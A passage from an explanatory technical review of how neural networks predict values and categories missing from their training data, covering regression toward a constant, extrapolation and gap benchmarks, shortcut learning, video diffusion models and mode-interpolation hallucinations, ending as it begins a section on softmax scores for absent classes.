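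The tendency can be useful if the best constant is a safe choice. Kang and colleagues tested this on a task with ten equally common classes, a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so a network that predicts the reward of each option should favour declining once its predictions approach the constant. A system that picked the option with the highest predicted reward declined more often on less familiar images. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, because declining is never the right label in its training data.

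### How the signal shrinks inside the network

Each layer multiplies the activations from the previous layer by a matrix of weights and adds its bias terms. Kang and colleagues propose that, after training, these matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, roughly those in which the activations of training examples lie. The activations of an unfamiliar input lie partly in other directions, and under this explanation the matrices shrink that part almost to zero.

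A unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 computes a weighted sum of 5 from activations of 3 and 4. Activations of 5 and 0 form a vector of the same length, 5, but give a sum of only 3 because they don't point in the direction of the weights. If an unfamiliar input loses 40% of its signal this way in each of three layers, 0.6³, or about 22%, remains. In a network whose output is 10 plus the signal, an input whose signal should have been 8 would then give a prediction of 11.7 instead of 18.

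When the signal is gone, the output depends only on the bias terms. Kang and colleagues argue that in a trained network these terms produce something close to the best constant prediction.

In 2023, researchers tested both parts of this explanation on networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, the weighted sums in the later layers became smaller, and a smaller share of the activations lay in the main directions of the next weight matrix. They also calculated that if the signal near the end of the networks were exactly zero, the output would be close to the best constant prediction for both cross-entropy and squared error. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, showed the same pattern on sketches and other artistic versions of the objects.

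Their theory supports the shrinking better than it supports the constant. It covers a simplified ReLU network that sorts inputs into two classes and is trained in infinitesimally small steps. In deep and wide networks of this kind, each weight matrix ends up responding almost entirely to a single direction, so an input whose representation in any layer has almost no component in that direction produces a very small output. If the network has one bias term at the end, training makes that term proportional to the sum of the labels, +1 or −1, of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. The bias term therefore approximates the best constant only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

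### Exceptions, and the assumption about labels

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which predictions moved away from the constant. One used adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. The other used a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its predictions toward the constant, but adding impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, made it predict higher ages. They suggest the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Activations grew instead of shrinking for both the adversarial images and the noisy faces, which fits the proposed mechanism but also means that unfamiliarity alone doesn't determine which way a prediction moves.

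The study also assumes that the distribution of target values changes little. Its distances are averages over whole test sets, so they can be compared only if the sets contain similar mixes of targets. A blurred photograph of a 40-year-old, for example, is an unfamiliar input with a familiar target. The study doesn't test a case where every target is above the training range, which would put the correct predictions far from the constant. Its mechanism could still apply there, because an absent target value usually comes with an unfamiliar input, but showing that requires experiments that remove target values from training.

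### Removing one property value at a time

In 2021, Schott and colleagues ran such experiments on 17 approaches to recovering an object's position, size, colour and other controlled properties from images. Ten were networks trained directly on labelled images, including convolutional networks and some with rotational symmetry built in. Three had already been trained on ImageNet. The other four first learned a compact representation of the images with few or no labels, and a small network then learned to predict the properties from it.

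The researchers split each dataset in four ways, each time putting about 30% of the images in the training set and the rest in the test set. The random split is a baseline. In the composition split, every value of every property occurs in training, but some combinations don't. The interpolation split removes values at intervals from training, such as 5, 15, 24 and 34 for positions numbered 0 to 39. The extrapolation split removes the highest values, such as positions 36 to 39.

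The R² scores of the ordinary convolutional network show how much the results depend on the images.

| Images | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes (dSprites) | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Solid shapes in a room (Shapes3D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Computer-generated faces (CelebGlow) | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Photographs of objects on a robotic finger (MPI3D) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

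The scores for flat shapes come from a version limited to rotations below 90 degrees. In the original, a square turned by 90 degrees looks the same, so some images have more than one correct answer.

On the robot photographs, the score fell to 0.35 on the composition split, where every individual value appears in the training data, so much of the difficulty with those images must come from unfamiliar combinations of values. Synthetic versions of the same scenes gave similar results, so using real photographs isn't the problem. Longer training, a deeper network and different amounts of regularisation (penalties that keep a network from fitting the training data too closely) didn't improve the convolutional network's extrapolation on the robot images.

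A high interpolation score can mean that the gaps were narrow rather than that the model learned to fill them, because Schott and colleagues compare the error with the variance of each property over the full dataset. Forty evenly spaced positions have a variance of about 133. A model that always predicted the position next to the missing one would have a squared error of 1 and so an R² of 0.99, even though it never predicted a missing value. Height in the robot photographs has only three settings, and the interpolation split removes the middle one, so the same mistake gives an R² of −0.5.

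The researchers then tested the models on images in which only one property had a value absent from training. Predictions of the other properties were nearly as accurate as on the random split, though they varied more. An absent size, for example, did not generally make the estimate of position much worse. Schott and colleagues therefore describe the models as fairly modular. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the shrinking explanation, in which the whole signal fades and every output approaches its own constant. At least in these images, the signal for one property must be able to fail without the signals for the others failing too.

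### How the models fail, and where

To see whether the predictions moved toward the mean, Schott and colleagues calculated a ratio for each property held out at the upper end:

r = |prediction − training mean| / |correct value − training mean|

In most cases the ratio was between 0 and 1, so the prediction was closer to the mean than the correct value was. They conclude that the models regress toward the mean of the training set. They are right about the direction, but the ratio alone doesn't show how far back the predictions went. The sensor's training mean is 10. If the correct value is 30, a prediction of 10 gives a ratio of 0, and a prediction of 20, the top of the training range, gives 0.5. Both ratios are below 1, but only 10 is the best constant prediction.

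Different models also made similar mistakes. On the flat shapes, the solid shapes and the robot photographs, the predictions of every pair of models for absent values had a correlation of at least 0.57. Their correlation with the correct values was −0.48 or lower, so predictions tended to be lower where the correct values were higher. Predicting a constant with random variation would have given a correlation near zero. The negative correlation would happen if the pull toward the mean grew stronger further outside the range. It could also come from differences between properties, if one correlation covers several of them. Some models did better on the faces, where their predictions had a weak positive correlation with the correct values.

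To locate the failure, the researchers replaced the image with an oracle representation, a list of the correct property values, and trained the small readout network on it using the same splits. The readout only had to copy its input or, in a second version, reverse its sign. It reached an R² of at least 0.99 on every split, including extrapolation. The readout can therefore produce values beyond the training range if its input continues beyond that range in a simple way. In models that learn a representation first, the main failure must lie in the step from image to representation.

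But the oracle makes the readout's task very easy. Schott and colleagues point out that the test doesn't cover representations that distort a property, such as one that stores the square of an object's size. The readout would then have to extend a square root beyond its training range, but a ReLU network continues curves as straight lines. So the result locates the failure only if the representation is supposed to vary in proportion to the property. Their measure of how cleanly a representation separates the properties had a correlation of 0.63 with performance, but the models built to separate them did worse overall than networks trained directly on labels.

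### Why a sensor network rises and an image network falls back

These findings are compatible with the result that ReLU networks continue in straight lines, because the two describe different changes to the input. When a single sensor reading is the only input, going from 10 to 20 doubles the input without changing its direction, so the signal passing through the weights keeps growing. An image consists of thousands of numbers, each with a fixed maximum, so it can't become ten times larger than a bright training image. But it can differ from the training images in thousands of directions, and the weights barely pass on changes in most of them.

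A ReLU network without bias terms can do both. Doubling every number in its input doubles every weighted sum, and therefore the output. If we keep the input's length but turn it to a direction that passes only 1% of the signal, the output shrinks by a factor of 100. Making the input 100 times larger would then restore the output's original size. The straight-line theorems apply as an input grows without limit, while the theory of Kang and colleagues covers inputs with a length of at most 1, so the two don't contradict each other.

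An unfamiliar signal shrinks more in deeper networks because the losses multiply. If each layer passes 60% of the signal, 60% remains after one layer but only 0.6% after ten. The single sensor loses none of its signal this way in the first layer, and most straight-line demonstrations use shallow networks with few inputs. This is probably why the two literatures describe neural networks' normal behavior so differently.

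Layer normalisation resets the activations to a fixed size, but it doesn't turn them back toward the directions of the next weight matrix, so the signal can shrink again immediately afterwards. In 2023, Kang and colleagues compared networks with no normalisation, with layer normalisation, and with batch normalisation, which standardises each activation using statistics from many examples. They found similar trends in all three. Layer normalisation also limits a network's output, but this is a different effect, because the output can level off at a value far from the best constant.

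In an example from *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, a transformer received 40 worked examples of a function of ten numbers before predicting its value at a new point. As the new point moved away from the training region along each of the ten axes, the predictions settled at finite values. When the inputs were three times as spread out as in training, the normalised error rose from 0.23 to 0.77, and beyond that it stayed close to the error of always predicting zero. An error of this size doesn't show that the predictions themselves were zero, though zero would be the best constant prediction if the targets average zero. Enlarging the targets instead raised the error more slowly, to 0.79 when their scale was ten times larger.

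The size of the activations in the later layers seems to be a better guide to whether a prediction will fall back toward familiar values than the distance from the training data. Activations grow when a sensor reading increases or an input is changed adversarially, and shrink when a digit is rotated. The prediction moves away from familiar values when they grow and toward them when they shrink. But most of this evidence is a correlation within particular networks, and nobody has shown that activation size predicts the outcome for tail values in general.

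### Molecules with extreme properties

*BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent test, comparing 15 models on ten molecular properties, including density, heat capacity and the energies of electrons. Eight properties come from QM9, a set of about 134,000 small molecules, and two from a set of 10,206 molecules that chemists have made. For each property, the researchers estimated how common each value was and removed the molecules with the rarest values (10% of QM9 and 1,000 from the smaller set). They also set aside a random sample of the remaining molecules as an ordinary test set and trained the models on the rest.

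If the values of a property have a single peak, this method removes both tails. If they have several peaks, it can also remove values between the peaks, so a few test values may lie in those gaps. In either case, the removed values are absent from training.

No model did well on all ten properties, and even the best had an average error about three times as large on absent values as on familiar ones. The root mean squared errors below are for two of the QM9 properties, in the dataset's units. One of these properties, the gap, is the difference between two electron energy levels.

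| Model | Heat capacity, familiar | Heat capacity, absent | Energy gap, familiar | Energy gap, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.375 | 3.362 | 0.0085 | 0.0371 |
| ChemBERTa (transformer) | 0.489 | 2.765 | 0.0104 | 0.0309 |
| ModernBERT (transformer) | 0.407 | 0.611 | 0.0095 | 0.0324 |
| GotenNet (uses 3D structure) | 0.197 | 0.302 | 0.0088 | 0.0229 |

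The random forest had a slightly smaller error than ModernBERT on familiar heat capacities, but its error on absent ones was more than five times as large. Across the benchmark, models that scored poorly on familiar values also did poorly on absent ones, but a good score on familiar values did not guarantee a good score on absent ones.

Antoniuk and colleagues plotted predicted values against correct ones and found that the models that did badly nearly always produced an S-shaped curve. The predictions followed the correct values through the middle of the range and flattened out at both ends. The models could often group the extreme molecules together but couldn't predict values beyond those in training. Because the predictions stayed near the edges instead of returning to the mean, the best constant prediction describes these failures only loosely.

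Computing R² over both tails together can make such a curve look more accurate than it is. Suppose a test covers sensor targets from −20 to 0 and from 20 to 40, and a model predicts 0 for the whole lower group and 20 for the whole upper group. Its R² is 0.69 over both groups together but −3 in each group alone. Antoniuk and colleagues therefore score each tail separately and average the results. Their score appears to be a squared correlation rather than the R² defined earlier, because a model with errors in the millions still gets 0.18 on one property. If so, a high score shows that predictions rise in line with the correct values within each tail, but not that they are at the right level.

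Some models did predict certain properties well. On zero-point energy, the vibrational energy that a molecule has even at absolute zero, GotenNet's error rose only from 0.00043 to 0.00053. This may be partly because such quantities tend to grow with the number of atoms, so a network that adds up a contribution from each atom can reach a new total by combining familiar contributions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ModernBERT also did well on zero-point energy and heat capacity, even though it processes molecules as strings of text and has no such rule built in. No model did well on the energy gap, the two electron energies used to calculate it, or the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is distributed. The researchers suspect that the models lack the necessary information about electrons.

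They also added some extreme molecules to the training data, which improved predictions for seven of the eight QM9 properties even though the added molecules made up only about 4% of the data. Because this made the absent values merely rare, it is evidence that a little coverage helps a great deal, not that the model has learned to extrapolate. A model that ranks molecules correctly can help find these examples even if its predicted values are too low. The researchers report that the most extreme molecules did get the most extreme predictions in plots for one network, Chemprop, which is a better result than the negative correlations of 2021.

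### Does pretraining help?

Pretraining had an inconsistent effect on extrapolation in the 2021 image experiments. It means training a network on a large general dataset before adapting it to a specific task, which might make fewer inputs unfamiliar. On the robot photographs, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet scored 0.54 on extrapolation, compared with 0.22 for the same design without pretraining. On the solid shapes, the pretrained network scored lower, at 0.46 compared with 0.63.

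The 2025 results on molecules are less encouraging. Antoniuk and colleagues compared three transformers pretrained to fill in missing parts of molecular descriptions with versions that had no pretraining. Pretraining reduced the average error on familiar values by 31% for ChemBERTa, 35% for MoLFormer and 12% for Regression Transformer. It made almost no difference to the average error on values absent from the training data, and for ChemBERTa and MoLFormer the correlation score within the tails fell by 39% and 53%.

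Another of their experiments comes close to separating the effect of absent values from that of unfamiliar inputs. They pretrained Chemprop to predict one property of every QM9 molecule, including the later test molecules, then froze most of its weights and trained the rest on a different property with the extreme values removed. Pretraining worsened predictions of the absent values when the correlation between the two properties was below 0.35. It improved them when the correlation was strong, presumably because the first property had already provided information about which molecules were extreme. The improvement evidently came from information about the missing part of the target range, not from familiarity with the inputs alone.

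The transformers in these comparisons have between 27 million and 111 million adjustable weights, which is small compared with general language models. Larger models are harder to test. Antoniuk and colleagues, who included a Llama language model in their benchmark, point out that it is hard to define which values are absent from training without knowing exactly what text a model was trained on. A molecule's density may be missing from the task's examples but present in the pretraining text, in which case a correct prediction could be recall rather than extrapolation.

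## Gaps in the middle of the range and the shortcuts they leave open

Outputs in a gap should be easier to predict than outputs in a tail, because the training data includes values on both sides. In the gap version of the sensor example (y = 2x), the training data has no readings between 4 and 6, and so no outputs between 8 and 12. Whether a network gets these outputs right depends on how it connects the two groups of training examples and on what else in the input separates them.

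### The straight join

A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces. If the function has no bend between 4 and 6, it runs in a straight line from 8 to 12 and is right at every reading in the gap. But a network can also fit the training data with bends. The rule

2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 4) + 4·ReLU(x − 5) − 2·ReLU(x − 6)

equals 2x at every training reading, but it stays at 8 from x = 4 to x = 5 and then climbs twice as fast to reach 12. At x = 5 it gives 8 instead of 10, and its R² in the gap is 0. Extra bends like these don't lower the training loss, so training has no particular reason to produce them, and the straight join is the more likely result.

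For a curved relation, the straight join is only approximately right. If the second derivative of the correct function never exceeds M in absolute value, the error of the join across a gap of width w is at most Mw²/8. For y = x², M is 2, so the error in a gap from 4 to 6 is at most 1, which it reaches at x = 5, where the join gives 26 instead of 25. A gap twice as wide allows four times the error. This is still far better than in a tail, where the error of a straight continuation can grow without limit. But the bound depends on how sharply the function curves inside the gap, where there is no data, and a wide enough gap could contain a full cycle of a sine wave that the data doesn't show.

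*Error Distribution Smoothing* (2025) uses the same two factors to define imbalance in regression. Its complexity-to-density ratio compares how complicated the function is in a region with how much data the region has. By this measure, sparse data is mainly a problem where the function is complicated.

### A lamp that marks the group

Now suppose the network has a second input, a lamp. In the training data the lamp is on whenever y is 12 or more and off whenever y is 8 or less. Let L be 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. A network can then fit every training example with the rule

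12L + g(x), where g(x) = 2x for readings up to 4 and g(x) = 2x − 12 for readings from 6

The lamp supplies the group, and the sensor supplies only the position within the group. Between 4 and 6, g has to get from 8 down to 0. If it does so in a straight line, the rule gives these predictions:

| Reading | Correct output | Lamp rule, lamp off | Lamp rule, lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 9 | 6 | 18 |
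| 5 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| 5.5 | 11 | 2 | 14 |

The predictions fall as the reading rises, and none of them lies between 8 and 12. If the lamp stays in one state throughout the gap, the rule's R² is −35 there, even though it is 1 on ordinary validation data. The training data doesn't show what the lamp does between 8 and 12. It might switch at 8, at 12 or at random.

A milder lamp rule also fits the training data. It outputs 2x, but never more than 8 when the lamp is off and never less than 12 when the lamp is on. At a reading of 5, it outputs 8 if the lamp is off and 12 if it is on, in each case the nearest trained value for that lamp setting.

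A linear model can't use either lamp rule. If it predicts ax + cL + b, it fits the examples with the lamp off only if a = 2 and b = 0, and it then fits those with the lamp on only if c = 0. Only a model flexible enough to treat the sensor differently when the lamp is on can learn a lamp rule.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

Both lamp rules are shortcuts, meaning rules that fit the training data but differ from the intended rule on other data. The standard reference is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which points out that many models can do well on test data from the same source as the training data, but only some of them match the intended solution. A popular story about a tank detector that learned to recognise the time of day is probably untrue, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. In a documented case, a network for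 diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors had made around lesions they judged to be cancerous.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) discuss the ink marks and distinguish that kind of failure from underspecification. A doctor's mark may reflect information that the image doesn't contain, so a model must use the mark to get the best possible validation score. The training data therefore conflicts with the task. The lamp example has no such conflict, because the intended rule, 2x, already scores perfectly. Its problem is underspecification, which means that the training procedure could return many models that score about equally on held-out data from the training source but differ elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues connect this to what causal inference calls a lack of positivity, which means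 that some combination of conditions has no chance of appearing in the data. In the lamp example, the data contains no reading of 5 with the lamp in either state.

The argument that a gap leaves room for a shortcut has four steps:

1. As long as the lamp behaves as it did in training, the lamp rule and 2x give different outputs only for readings between 4 and 6.
2. The gap removes every example with such a reading, from the validation data as well as from the training data.
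3. Neither the training loss nor the validation score can therefore tell the two rules apart.
4. Training still ends with one set of weights, so something other than the examples must determine which rule those weights compute. It could be the architecture, the random starting weights, the optimisation procedure or the relative sizes of the inputs.

The network's output in the gap therefore depends on a bias built into training, and this bias may not favour the intended rule.

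The lamp may not always behave as the first step assumes. Suppose it fails once, so that the training data includes a reading of 8 with the lamp off and a target of 16. The lamp rule gives 4, so this example distinguishes the rules. But if it is one example in 10,000, its squared error of 144 adds only about 0.014 to the average loss, and training may take a long time to correct it.

The argument also doesn't establish which rule training will produce. In the lamp example, 2x needs a single ReLU unit and the lamp rule needs several, so training may well favour the intended rule. A good validation score is therefore no evidence that the network is either right or wrong in the gap.

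D'Amour and colleagues give evidence that the choice can be arbitrary. In 2020 they retrained networks for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The retrained networks scored about equally on ordinary held-out data but differed on tests of particular behaviours, and some that differed only in their seed encoded different shortcuts. Variation between networks is the sign of underspecification, because a drop in performance that affects all of them equally could come from a conflict between the data and the task. In the lamp example, underspecification would show up as networks with equal validation scores that predict 10, 12 and 16 for the same reading of 5 with the lamp on.

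Even if retrained networks agree, they could all be using a shortcut, because they may share the same built-in bias. Schott and colleagues found that even quite different architectures made similar mistakes on values absent from the training data.

### How the size of a feature affects its use

Some of the preference comes from how prominent each feature is in the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the correct label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. To vary the two separately, they generated examples with a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers. The sign of one number, the core feature, matched the label 90% of the time. The sign of the other, the shortcut feature, matched it no more often than that. They multiplied each number by a chosen size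 and a random 100-dimensional direction, then added the results to make the network's input. Increasing a feature's size makes it more available without making it more predictive.

In a 2023 study, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on 900 combinations of the two features, including many where the features pointed to different labels. They measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier did, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the two features were equally accurate, the networks relied more on the larger one. If the shortcut was large enough, they relied on it more even though it was less accurate, and one such network scored 0.53. The bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in those with linear units.

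They also derived the direction of the bias for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let a be the size of a feature and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, which is larger for more accurate features. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to the one with the larger product aμ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so the less accurate feature has more influence once it is more than 1.24 times as large. The proof relies on several approximations, and the two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so the effect could be tiny near that threshold. The experiments that showed a strong bias used far larger ratios, such as 64.

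Size has a similar effect in images. Hermann and colleagues made pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and varied the size of each shape. A standard 18-layer image network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less accurate guide. They also trained the network to tell water birds from land birds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. As the match became more reliable in training, the network's accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell by more than the best statistical classifier's would. Accuracy rose when the researchers made the background smaller or removed its colour.

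The experiments have no gap, and their training data includes examples in which the two features disagree, so training had some evidence against the shortcut. The lamp example provides no such evidence. These results suggest that if the inputs were photographs with a bright lamp filling half the frame and a thin needle on a dial, networks would often use the lamp rather than the needle to determine the group.

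Later work complicates the distinction between predictivity and availability. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied a shortcut's correlation with the correct label and found that the shortcut's measured availability rose with the correlation. It also found a second shortcut in the bird pictures, caused by land birds being the majority. Its measure can miss a shortcut that the network learns after another, so a low measured availability doesn't show that a feature is harmless.

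### When a constant prediction is right

In the gap example, a network that ignores its input and always outputs the training mean, 10, is right at a reading of 5, and its average error across the gap is 1. The first lamp rule fits the training data perfectly, but its average error in the gap is 6 if the lamp doesn't change state there. Ranking networks by their error in the gap would therefore put one that has learned nothing about its inputs above one with a perfect validation score.

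A more capable network can succeed by the same accident. Suppose a network trained with squared error gets a reading of 5, which fits neither group well, and its prediction amounts to an equal mixture of the two group averages, 4 and 16. The prediction is then 10, which is correct for that reading even though neither group average is. Falling back toward the mean moves a prediction toward the correct answer in a central gap, but away from it in a tail.

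Measuring R² within the gap partly reveals the accident, because a constant prediction of 10 scores 0 there. Moving the gap away from the mean reveals it more clearly.

### Ages missing from a set of faces

Yang and colleagues' 2021 face-age experiment is one of the few large tests with separate results for gaps and tails. Errors were smaller in the gaps than in the tails, but some of that difference may come from the accident just described, since a prediction near the mean gives a smaller error in the middle of the range than at the ends.

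Yang and colleagues also report the geometric mean of the errors, which is low when many predictions are almost exact. It was 5.33 years for ages with training data, or 57% of the ordinary mean error for those ages, and 14.41 years for ages in the gaps, or 89% of the ordinary mean error there. The errors in the gaps must therefore have been closer to one another in size, with relatively few near zero. This would happen if the network often predicted ages from the training data that were some distance from the true age, but averages can't show which ages it predicted.

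Their analysis of the network's internal features suggests why the straight join can fail on images. They averaged the features of the faces at each age and compared the averages. Ages 25 to 35 had nearly the same features as age 30, as expected. But the features for ages 0 to 6, which had few training images, also resembled those for age 30, and age 1 was more similar to 30 than age 17 was. The researchers attribute this to ages with few images taking on the features of the most common ages. A straight join across a gap works only if the features change steadily with age, so that a missing age falls between its neighbours.

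Yang and colleagues proposed a two-part remedy. Label smoothing replaces the number of examples at each age with a weighted average of the counts at that age and nearby ages, then weights the loss by the inverse of that average. Suppose every trained age has 100 examples, and the average gives a weight of 1/2 to the age itself and 1/4 to each neighbour. An age next to a gap then has a smoothed count of 75, so each of its examples gets a third more weight than one far from the gap. Feature smoothing averages the mean and covariance of the features across nearby ages, then shifts and rescales each image's features to match those averages.

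Both parts give more influence to the ages around the gaps, but neither adds information about the missing ages themselves. Feature smoothing alone reduced the error in the gaps by only 0.30 years, while the two together reduced it by 2.42 years. Even with both, the error was 13.71 years in the gaps, compared with 8.11 for ages that had data. Some datasets have such gaps naturally. Yang and colleagues note that their sentence-similarity and health-score datasets both have target values without any training examples.

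### Video models trained on slow and fast motion

The test closest to the sensor example used generated video. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Bingyi Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on videos of a simulated ball moving at constant speed. (The 2023 work on best constant predictions is by a different Kang.) Diffusion models learn to remove noise from corrupted examples, and they generate new examples by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. The model received the first three frames of a video and generated the rest. Three frames are enough to determine the ball's speed, so the model only had to continue the motion at that speed.

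In one experiment from 2024, the training speeds ran from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0. When the first frames showed a speed between the two groups, the generated ball tended to slow down or speed up until it resembled one of them, rather than settling at 2.5, the middle of the range. A model trained to predict a single speed with squared error can average two alternatives and land in the gap, whereas a model that generates samples can produce either one. Generative models are therefore less likely to get a missing speed right by accidental averaging, which makes the failure easier to see.

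The width of the gap made a large difference. With a narrower gap, the model continued clips correctly at most of the missing speeds. Putting part of the missing range back into the training data also helped. Bingyi Kang and colleagues kept the number of clips at 200,000, so the improvement must have come from better coverage.

More data without better coverage did little to reduce errors on speeds and sizes beyond the training range. A medium-sized model's average error in speed was 0.433 when trained on 30,000 clips, 0.328 on 300,000 and 0.358 on 3 million. A larger model trained on 3 million clips had an error of 0.012 on familiar motion and 0.427 outside the range.

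Another experiment seems to contradict the result for wide gaps. Two balls with different starting speeds collided, and the researchers removed square regions from the set of speed pairs used in training. If training data surrounded the missing square, the error inside it was close to the error on pairs seen in training. According to the project page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, this was true even when the square was very large.

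The difference probably arises because the single-ball training data contained no middle speeds at all, while the collision data lacked only certain combinations of speeds. Each ball's speed still appeared in training, paired with other speeds of its partner. The speeds after the collision may not have been absent either. If two balls of equal mass collide elastically, for example, they exchange speeds. The hole is therefore a gap in the inputs but not necessarily in the outputs, so the collision result is much weaker evidence that the model can produce an absent value.

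Bingyi Kang and colleagues also created a gap as a side effect of their experiment's design. They trained a model on balls moving right at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 and tested it on speeds below that range, from 1.0 to 2.5. The generated balls moved in the right direction but too fast. The researchers then added mirror images of the clips, a common way to enlarge a dataset. With leftward motion counted as negative, the training velocities now ran from −4.0 to −2.5 and from 2.5 to 4.0, and the test velocities lay in the gap between them. The new model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction after the first frames. The added clips were all physically correct, but they gave the model a second range of familiar velocities that it could generate instead of the correct slow ones.

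### Colour as a lamp

The same researchers tested which feature determines the training example that a generated video comes to resemble. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 test cases, the model kept the colour and changed the shape, so a blue ball became a blue square. After similar tests on other pairs of features, they ranked colour as the strongest influence, followed by size, speed and shape.

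The test of colour against speed closely resembles the lamp example. According to the project page, the training balls were either blue and fast or red and slow. When the first three frames showed a slow blue ball, the generated ball moved much faster than it should have, and no ball changed colour. The model could have worked out the speed from those frames, but its output followed the colour instead. The test shows which feature determines the output when colour and speed point to different training groups. It doesn't involve a gap, because a slow blue ball is a new combination of familiar values.

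The ranking is uncertain. For colour against size, the published paper used only two extreme sizes, 0.7 and 1.4, and reports that the size changed in all 202 test cases. The project page describes only slight shifts in size, and reports that models usually kept both size and speed when the combination was unfamiliar. The strength of a shortcut may therefore depend on how far apart the trained values are. The ranking also comes from tests with coloured shapes on a plain background, and may not hold for other images.

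Difficulty in measuring speed from the frames is unlikely to be the main cause of the models' errors. The project page describes a test of this on collisions, in which the model also received the starting state as numbers or as text. Outside the training distribution, the numbers made the errors slightly larger and the text made them much larger.

Studies from 2026 test related behaviour in other video generators, but none reproduces the gap experiment. *Motion Without State* (2026) gave nine models the same physical law and starting state and changed only the visible scene. Inputs that apply to the whole clip determined where the moving object ended up and how fast it went, and the models didn't carry a physical state forward from one moment to the next. Whole-clip inputs therefore seem to affect motion much as colour did in the earlier tests. *PhysWeep* (2026) tests the idea that models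 asked for out-of-range physics fall back on familiar cases, which it calls case-clamping. This is hard to measure, because only one of 110 attempts to generate a pendulum outside the normal range with LTX-Video passed the study's checks.

### When filling the gap is the error

In the examples so far, the correct answer lies in the gap and the network fails to produce it. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, studied the opposite case, in which a model produces values in a gap that should stay empty. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow peaks at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Some of the 100 million numbers they then generated fell between the peaks. A draw from the true distribution lands more than six standard deviations from its peak about twice in a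 billion times, so 100 million draws would usually contain none that far out.

This happened because the network smoothed out a sudden change. At each step, a diffusion model moves a point in a direction given by the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density. When almost no noise remains, the correct score is about −200 just below 1.5, which pushes the point toward 1, and about +200 just above 1.5, which pushes it toward 2. The score switches between these values over a stretch only about 0.02 wide. The trained network learned a more gradual switch, so points near the middle get a weaker push and can stay there. When Aithal and colleagues used the exact score instead of the network's, no numbers fell between the peaks.

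More training data reduced the number of stray values, and so did greater distance between peaks. After the researchers moved the third peak from 3 to 4, far fewer stray values fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. In a two-dimensional version with 25 peaks, stray points appeared only between peaks that were nearest neighbours.

They found similar errors in images. In one training set, each image was divided into three columns, which could contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon respectively. No training image had two copies of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated images did. In the network's internal representation, an image with two squares fell between training images with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. The model wasn't averaging their pixels. The share of such errors grew when the researchers trained new models on the output of earlier ones.

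Aithal and colleagues hypothesize that the same process explains why image generators draw hands with too many fingers. A model they trained on 5,000 photographs of hands generated hands with six to eight fingers. But if every hand in the training set has five fingers, six is above the range of trained counts, not between two of them. The explanation therefore depends on some intermediate point in the internal representation, perhaps between two hand poses, and the experiment doesn't identify one.

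In both diffusion studies, the models filled narrow gaps more readily than wide ones. The comparison is loose, because the video model received frames showing a middle speed, while the number model's input didn't indicate a value between the peaks. Filling a narrow gap was correct for the ball, which can move at speeds between slow and fast, but wrong for the three peaks, because values between them don't occur.

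This also limits detectors of such errors. Aithal and colleagues found that a stray sample tends to keep changing during the last steps of generation, while an ordinary one settles. By measuring this variation, they could remove 95% of the stray numbers and keep 98% of the genuine ones. On images of hands, the method removed 80% of the faulty images and kept 81% of the good ones. But if the values in a gap are real and merely missing from the training set, a filter that discards unsettled samples could discard correct answers too. The training data looks the same whether the missing values are possible or impossible, so deciding whether to fill a gap requires outside knowledge.

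## Categories missing from the training labels

A digit classifier trained without images of 3s has no neighbouring labels to interpolate between, so any information it has about 3s must come from a source other than labelled examples.

A classifier can also fail on 3s because it has no output for them. Suppose one classifier has nine outputs, for the digits other than 3, and another has all ten, but neither trains on a 3. Given an image of a 3, both will probably name one of the other nine digits, so their answers don't show which classifier lacks the output. The nine-output classifier needs a new output before it can recognize 3s, and that output's weights usually start out random, so its scores carry no information at first. The ten-output classifier already has an output for 3, but training has adjusted that output's weights using only images of other digits.

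### Why training lowers the score of a missing category

The last layer of a classifier gives each class k a score z_k, also called a logit. The softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities:

q_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_10))

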